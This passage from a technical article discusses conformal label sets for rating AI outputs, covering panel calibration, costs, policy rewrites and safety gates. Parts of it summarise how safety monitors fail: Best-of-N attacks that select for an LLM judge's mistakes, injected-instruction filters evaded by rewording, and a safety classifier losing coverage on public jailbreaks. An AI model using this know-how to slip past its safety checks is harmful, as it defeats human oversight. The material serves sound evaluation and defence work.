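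That drawback could be serious in safety reviews. If the set is {safe} but a reviewer recognises a coded threat, she should be able to overrule the set with a written reason. This may lower average accuracy a little, but it keeps knowledge that the judge lacks. Hullman and colleagues explain that even a perfectly calibrated judge can use only the information it has, so a reviewer who knows more may also be right to reject its probability estimate.

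In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman described an experiment from her lab that was less favorable to sets. People labeled images with no help, with a model's top prediction, with its top ten predictions, or with a conformal set. On images like those in the model's training data, sets offered little advantage over the other displays and reduced accuracy for some kinds of image. On altered images, people were slightly more accurate with sets, even though the sets for the hardest images contained about 61 labels on average.

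She also doubts that the guarantee still holds once people act on the sets. Their decisions can change which cases come up later, and the team often doesn't learn the true labels soon enough to recalibrate. Even when coverage is valid, a reviewer can pick the wrong label from a set that contains the right one. The reviewer may also mistake 95% coverage for the chance that the particular set in front of her contains the right label. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose an answer from the conformal set at a rate close to its stated coverage. If the real coverage is much lower for some kinds of reply, reviewers will probably trust the sets for those replies too much.

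Hullman still thinks a set with a misleading guarantee could be useful if it makes people consider more possibilities. That is plausible for severity levels, where a reviewer might not have thought of level 3, but less so for {safe, unsafe}, because the reviewer already knows both options.

The best record therefore depends on what the team will do with it:

| Purpose | Best record | Main condition |
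|---|---|---|
| Block or allow a reply when one error costs more | Label distribution | The team calibrates it on individual ratings |
| Avoid the worst outcome for dangerous content | Label set | Coverage is high for the dangerous labels |
| Show a reviewer which severity levels remain possible | Label set | She may choose a level outside it |
| Use a judge's labels without human review | Single label or abstention | The guarantee applies to the answers the judge gives |
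| Show how far people disagree about a reply | Vote shares | Usually more than 10 raters judge it |
| Resolve a recurring dispute about a rule | Single label after a policy ruling | Someone has the authority to decide |

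## What does a pipeline need to keep the guarantee valid in use?

A coverage guarantee applies to one batch of outputs, one pool of raters and one version of the policy. A team has to fix all three before it collects ratings, and usually has to recalibrate when one of them changes.

### Calibrating on a large panel

Suppose a team can afford only three ratings for most of a model's outputs, but wants label sets that contain the label a large panel would choose. It could work in this order:

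1. Fix the policy text, the label space and the reference label, here the majority label of 50 people from a named population.
2. Generate all 10,500 outputs, then draw 500 of them at random for the panel.
3. Have 50 people rate each of the 500 and three people rate each of the other 10,000. Run an LLM judge on all of them.
4. Compute every label's score from three ratings and the judge's answers.
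5. Set the threshold on 400 of the panel's outputs.
6. Count how many sets for the remaining 100 contain the panel's label.
7. If the count is acceptable, record sets for the 10,000 routine outputs.

Drawing the 500 at random from a finished batch makes them exchangeable with the rest, even if many outputs share a prompt or come from a clever attacker. Convenience samples lack this exchangeability. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that calibration data are often collected to show how a judge errs, while test data reflect realistic use, and that corrections can fail when the two differ.

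The score may use only information that is also available for routine outputs. For each panel output, the team computes the score from three of the 50 ratings, picked at random. If it used all 50, the scores would fit the panel's labels too well, the threshold would be too strict, and the routine sets would miss too often.

A simple score is 1 minus the average of the judge's share and the raters' share for a label. The tea reply had ratings of 0, 1 and 1, and the judge gave the four levels 46%, 42%, 10% and 2%. The averages are 40%, 54%, 5% and 1%, so the scores are 0.60, 0.46, 0.95 and 0.99, and a threshold of 0.90 gives the set {0, 1}. A fitted model would probably predict the panel's label better, but the team would have to fit it on separate items.

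With 400 calibration outputs and a 90% target, actual coverage has a standard deviation of 1.5 points under the Beta law. The check on 100 outputs is less precise. If true coverage is 90%, 17 or more misses occur only about 2% of the time, so a count that high suggests a fault. This test would catch a drop to 75% coverage about 98% of the time, but a drop to 85% only a third of the time. The team should also report a lower confidence limit, as Mouzouni does for reliability estimates. For 90 successes out of 100, the one-sided 95% limit is about 84%.

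If 4% of outputs are unsafe, only about 16 of the 400 calibration outputs will be unsafe, too few for 95% label-conditional coverage. To find more, the team can collect the three routine ratings first and then choose the panel's outputs with unequal but known probabilities. Suppose a fifth of the outputs look suspicious to a rater or the judge, and this fifth contains 90% of the unsafe ones. If half of the panel's outputs come from that fifth, the panel will see about 46 unsafe outputs instead of 20.

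The team must then weight each calibration output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 8.4 for a suspicious output and 33.6 for any other. These weights are exact because the team chose the sampling probabilities. But a single unsafe output from the unsuspicious group would carry about 8% of the total weight for "unsafe", which is enough to set the threshold by itself when the target is 95%.

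The panel can still share a mistake, so the team also needs some anchors settled by other evidence.

### What the panel costs

The panel supplies 500 × 50 = 25,000 ratings, and the routine outputs need 10,000 × 3 = 30,000. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness evaluations, budgets for a conservative 25 judgments per hour. At that speed, the panel takes 1,000 hours and the routine ratings take 1,200. At the 45 cents per item that DIVE paid, the panel costs $11,250 and the routine ratings cost $13,500.

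So calibration adds 83% to the cost of the routine ratings. With 100,000 routine outputs, it would add only 8%, if they all belonged to the batch the team sampled.

Whether 50 raters per output is the right number depends on the reference label. If a population splits 60 to 40, a panel of 50 picks the majority's label 90% of the time and ties 4% of the time. An odd number would prevent ties between two labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons between models using the DICES ratings. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

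Other reference labels require far fewer ratings. Counting the three routine ratings for each output, 500 outputs need 4,000 ratings if the reference is the ruling of five trained people, and 2,000 if it is one random rater's answer.

### Using every rating of an output

More ratings per output still help when the reference is a random rater's answer. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows how to calibrate on all of them. Each calibration output gets the same total weight, divided equally among its ratings. The new output also gets that weight, placed at a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

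When every output has the same number of ratings, Monte Carlo conformal prediction with several draws per item uses this same threshold. Stutz and colleagues proved only 1 − 2α coverage for it, but the theorem by Lee and colleagues gives the full 1 − α. The stronger guarantee holds because, if the new output also had a full set of ratings, a random one of them would be equally likely to have any of the scores. Its score would therefore have at least a 90% chance of lying at or below the 90th percentile of all the scores. The team doesn't know the new output's scores, but treating them as infinite can only raise the threshold.

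A second method from Lee and colleagues uses pairs of ratings of the same item. It limits the average of the squared miss rates to α², which penalises sets that miss many raters on a few outputs. Take the earlier example in which raters split 60 to 40 on 30% of outputs. A single label for one of these misses 40% of raters, and 0.4² is 0.16. To keep the average at 0.01, the pipeline can leave at most

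0.01 / 0.16 = 6.25%

of all outputs with a single label despite a split. It has to show both labels for nearly four in five contested outputs, compared with one in six under ordinary aggregated coverage. This is probably the better target for a team that wants its records to reveal disputes. The price is wider sets, especially when the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

### What to store for each output

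| Field | Example for the tea reply | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0, 1, 1, with a code for each rater | Recalculating the set for another reference label |
| Rater pool | US adults, recruited in May 2026 | Seeing whose judgment the coverage refers to |
| Policy version | Medical advice, 2.1 | Finding records that a rewrite affects |
| Reference label | Majority of a 50-person panel | Checking coverage against the right label |
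| α | 0.10, marginal | Reading the guarantee correctly |
| Calibration batch | Batch 7, with the model, judge version, score formula and threshold | Recomputing the set and detecting reuse outside the batch |
| Label set | {0, 1} | Seeing which labels remained possible |
| Later verdict | 0, with the reviewer's reason and date | Separating a decision from the evidence before it |

The pipeline must keep the original label set when it records the later verdict, so that the team can measure how often the sets were right. If the team chose outputs for the panel with unequal probabilities, it should store those probabilities too.

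Some recent evaluations already keep much of this information. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 customer-service episodes on three questions. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 episodes. The released data include the labels from before adjudication and a written justification for each adjudicated label. Im also recorded how many of the 2,160 original episodes each sampled episode represents.

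The policy-compliance labels in that study show why versions matter. The two people agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, so they clarified the criterion and judged compliance again, which raised agreement to 74%. Mixing labels from the two rounds would combine judgments made under slightly different criteria.

In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters each rated 528 items and locked their files before preset rules selected 100 of the items for joint resolution, so neither could change an independent rating during the discussion.

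A pipeline can store raw ratings without publishing them. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, plans to keep the history of each adjudicated label but release no individual votes. Publishing vote counts without rater codes might be a reasonable compromise, since outsiders could then recalculate vote shares.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) instead built a dataset with one definitive label per item. They acknowledge that a single label can erase meaningful ambiguity, which they plan to record in future work.

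### A new model

Because calibration is expensive, a team will want to reuse its threshold for the next model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists reasons reuse can fail, including harder prompts, unfamiliar training methods and gradual change between model generations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well LLM judges recognised correct and incorrect answers from two models. The measure, Youden's J, is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of incorrect ones it rejects, minus 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large as judge scored 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which is close to guessing. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could reverse which model appeared better. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller and could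 have been due to chance.

Accuracy alone won't reveal a loss of coverage. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested network-attack classifiers on a new dataset without changing their thresholds. Two of them still chose the right category 77% to 78% of the time, but their label sets had zero coverage. Their confidence had fallen, so the old thresholds excluded even correct top-ranked labels.

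A team can watch for such changes without new labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the distribution of recent classifier scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching control stream. But the changes mostly inserted harmful prompts into harmless traffic, so the result doesn't show that the monitor detects falling coverage. Varied harmless traffic raised one classifier's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

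Weighting the calibration items can help if the mix of outputs changes but similar outputs would still get the same labels. If code rises from 20% to 60% of outputs, each calibration item with code counts three times and every other item counts half. As with doubtful labels, the guarantee holds only if the weights are the true ones, and weighting can't account for a kind of output that the calibration set lacks.

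Leong estimated weights by training a simple model to distinguish old prompts from new ones. For Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, coverage had fallen from 89% to 54% on public jailbreaks. Weighting recovered only 2 points because the simple model separated the two groups perfectly, which gave every calibration item the same minimum weight. Compressing the text representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage to 88.5%. The test was harsh because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which violates the assumption behind the weights.

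The safest remedy is to have a panel rate a random sample of the new model's outputs. Checking 100 outputs with 50 ratings each takes 5,000 ratings. If coverage has fallen, the team needs a full calibration sample. Reusing many of the old prompts makes the cause of a drop easier to find. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set unchanged between evaluation cycles.

### Red-teaming that adapts

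A red-teamer tries to provoke unsafe outputs and chooses each new prompt after seeing which earlier ones worked. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines a related case in which new inputs depend on earlier data, but the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in theory work for any joint distribution. The general method requires far too much computation to be practical, but the paper derives practical methods for some algorithms that choose their own data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary weights for individual items are not enough, because they ignore the dependence between rounds.

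A person inventing attacks usually has no selection rule that the team can write down, though an automated attacker may. No known practical method restores the guarantee for that person's next prompt. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) calls fully relaxing exchangeability an open problem.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a filter that blocks injected instructions in an agent's tool calls. After attackers stopped copying the instructions word for word, the filter with a fixed threshold let through 4.8% of violations on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating a related filter on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.04%.

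Some attacks also select for a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 responses to variations of a prompt and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful, which came from both direct requests and attacks. They labeled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful.

The team can detect a problem by comparing coverage on random samples from early and late rounds. It can also wait until the campaign ends, draw a random calibration sample from all the outputs, and label the rest. The guarantee then holds for that campaign but not for the next one.

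### Several responses to one prompt

A random sample from a finished batch remains valid when outputs share prompts, but shared prompts can cause a problem when the team applies the threshold to new prompts. Suppose 10 easy prompts supply 90 calibration responses each and 100 other prompts supply one each. The easy prompts then contribute 90% of the scores but make up only 9% of the prompts, so the threshold may be too strict for new prompts.

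The method from Lee and colleagues fixes this by giving each prompt equal weight, however many responses it has. It guarantees 1 − α coverage for a response to a new prompt if the prompts are exchangeable. At a 90% target it needs at least nine prompts, because eight are too few to guarantee that coverage for a new prompt, even with 500 responses among them.

Drawing one response per prompt also works, but the result depends on which responses the team draws. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) recommends repeating the draw and combining the results. If the team already has ratings for some responses to the new prompt, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a way to use them. The team can compare coverage between prompts to see whether prompts matter.

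### Outputs selected because raters disagreed

Suppose sets cover the panel's label for 97% of outputs on which three raters agree and 62% of those on which they split. If a fifth of outputs have split votes, overall coverage is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 90%.

A reviewer who receives only the items with split votes sees sets with 62% coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that a guarantee for all items can fail on a subset selected by a rule based on the data.

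If the selection of each output doesn't depend on the other outputs, the team can apply the rule to the three sampled ratings of each calibration output and calibrate on the outputs selected. A fifth of 400 outputs leaves 80, so coverage will vary by a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If selection does depend on the other outputs, as when the 200 most disputed ones go to review, the team needs a method such as the one in *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), which provides coverage conditional on selection.

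No method can recover information that the selection removed entirely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only responses that a judge had flagged, because labeling the rest would have cost too much. Its data can show how often the judge raises false alarms, but not how many harmful responses the judge misses.

### A rewritten policy

A new policy can change the correct label for an old output, so weighting doesn't help. The team can reuse the outputs, but the panel has to rate them again under the new policy and the judge has to rescore them. If only the judge changes, the panel's labels remain valid, so the team can recalibrate without new human ratings.

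The judge may not follow the new policy. Reynolds cites a benchmark in which judges given modified safety definitions changed 5% of their predictions on average, although applying the definitions faithfully required changing more than 15%. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hypothesises that safety training gives judges strong priors about severe harms, which a policy barely changes.

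*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges responded correctly to a switch from a strict policy to a lenient one, but also changed some verdicts when only the policy's wording changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to equivalent wording under one base policy and the most sensitive under another. The team should therefore test the judge on the exact policy text it will use. If the judge's verdicts don't reflect a rewritten policy, recalibration can restore coverage but may make the sets much wider.

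### Turning a set into a yes or no

A gate has to allow or block each output. The simplest cautious rule blocks any output whose set contains "unsafe", so an unsafe output passes only if its set omits that label.

With 95% marginal coverage, the label set can omit the true label for up to 5% of all outputs, so if 4% of outputs are unsafe, the gate could pass all of them. With 95% label-conditional coverage for "unsafe", the gate passes at most 5% of the unsafe outputs, or 0.2% of all outputs. If the gate passes only 10% of all outputs, 2% of those it passes could still be unsafe.

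False alarms grow directly with set size. With two labels,

false-alarm rate = average set size for safe outputs − coverage of safe outputs.

The table assumes 10,000 outputs, 400 of them unsafe, and 95% coverage for both labels, so the gate blocks 380 unsafe outputs.

| Average set size for safe outputs | False-alarm rate | Safe outputs blocked | Unsafe share of blocked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
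| 1.05 | 10% | 960 | 28% |
| 1.15 | 20% | 1,920 | 17% |
| 1.45 | 50% | 4,800 | 7% |

On the severity scale, where only level 0 is safe, every set with two or more labels contains an unsafe one. The rule then blocks every output except those with the set {0}.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) supports a more flexible rule for a risk-averse team that knows only the sets and their marginal coverage. The team compares the worst outcome of each action across the labels in the set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Hullman and colleagues note that this result requires α to be at most one half.

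On the severity scale, this rule can be less strict than the simple one. Suppose the loss from allowing an output is 0, 1, 10 or 100 for levels 0 to 3, and the loss from blocking is 2 at level 0 and 0 otherwise. For {0, 1}, the worst loss is 1 for allowing and 2 for blocking, so the gate allows the tea reply. It would block {0, 2}, because the worst loss from allowing is then 10. The team gets fewer false alarms but no longer has a limit on missed level-1 outputs.

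Comparing only the worst outcomes within the set leaves out how bad the outcome could be when the true label is outside it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead considers the expected loss under the worst distribution that coverage allows. Suppose every set in a batch is {safe}, blocking a safe output has a loss of 1, and allowing a harmful one has a loss of 50. At 95% coverage, allowing everything could give an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per output, compared with at most 1 for blocking everything. On this evidence alone, the team would need coverage above 98% to justify allowing the batch.

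The gate also needs a rule for empty sets. An empty set doesn't contain "unsafe", so the simple rule would allow the output. But a sudden rise in empty sets may mean that the threshold no longer fits, so the gate should block outputs with empty sets until someone has reviewed them.
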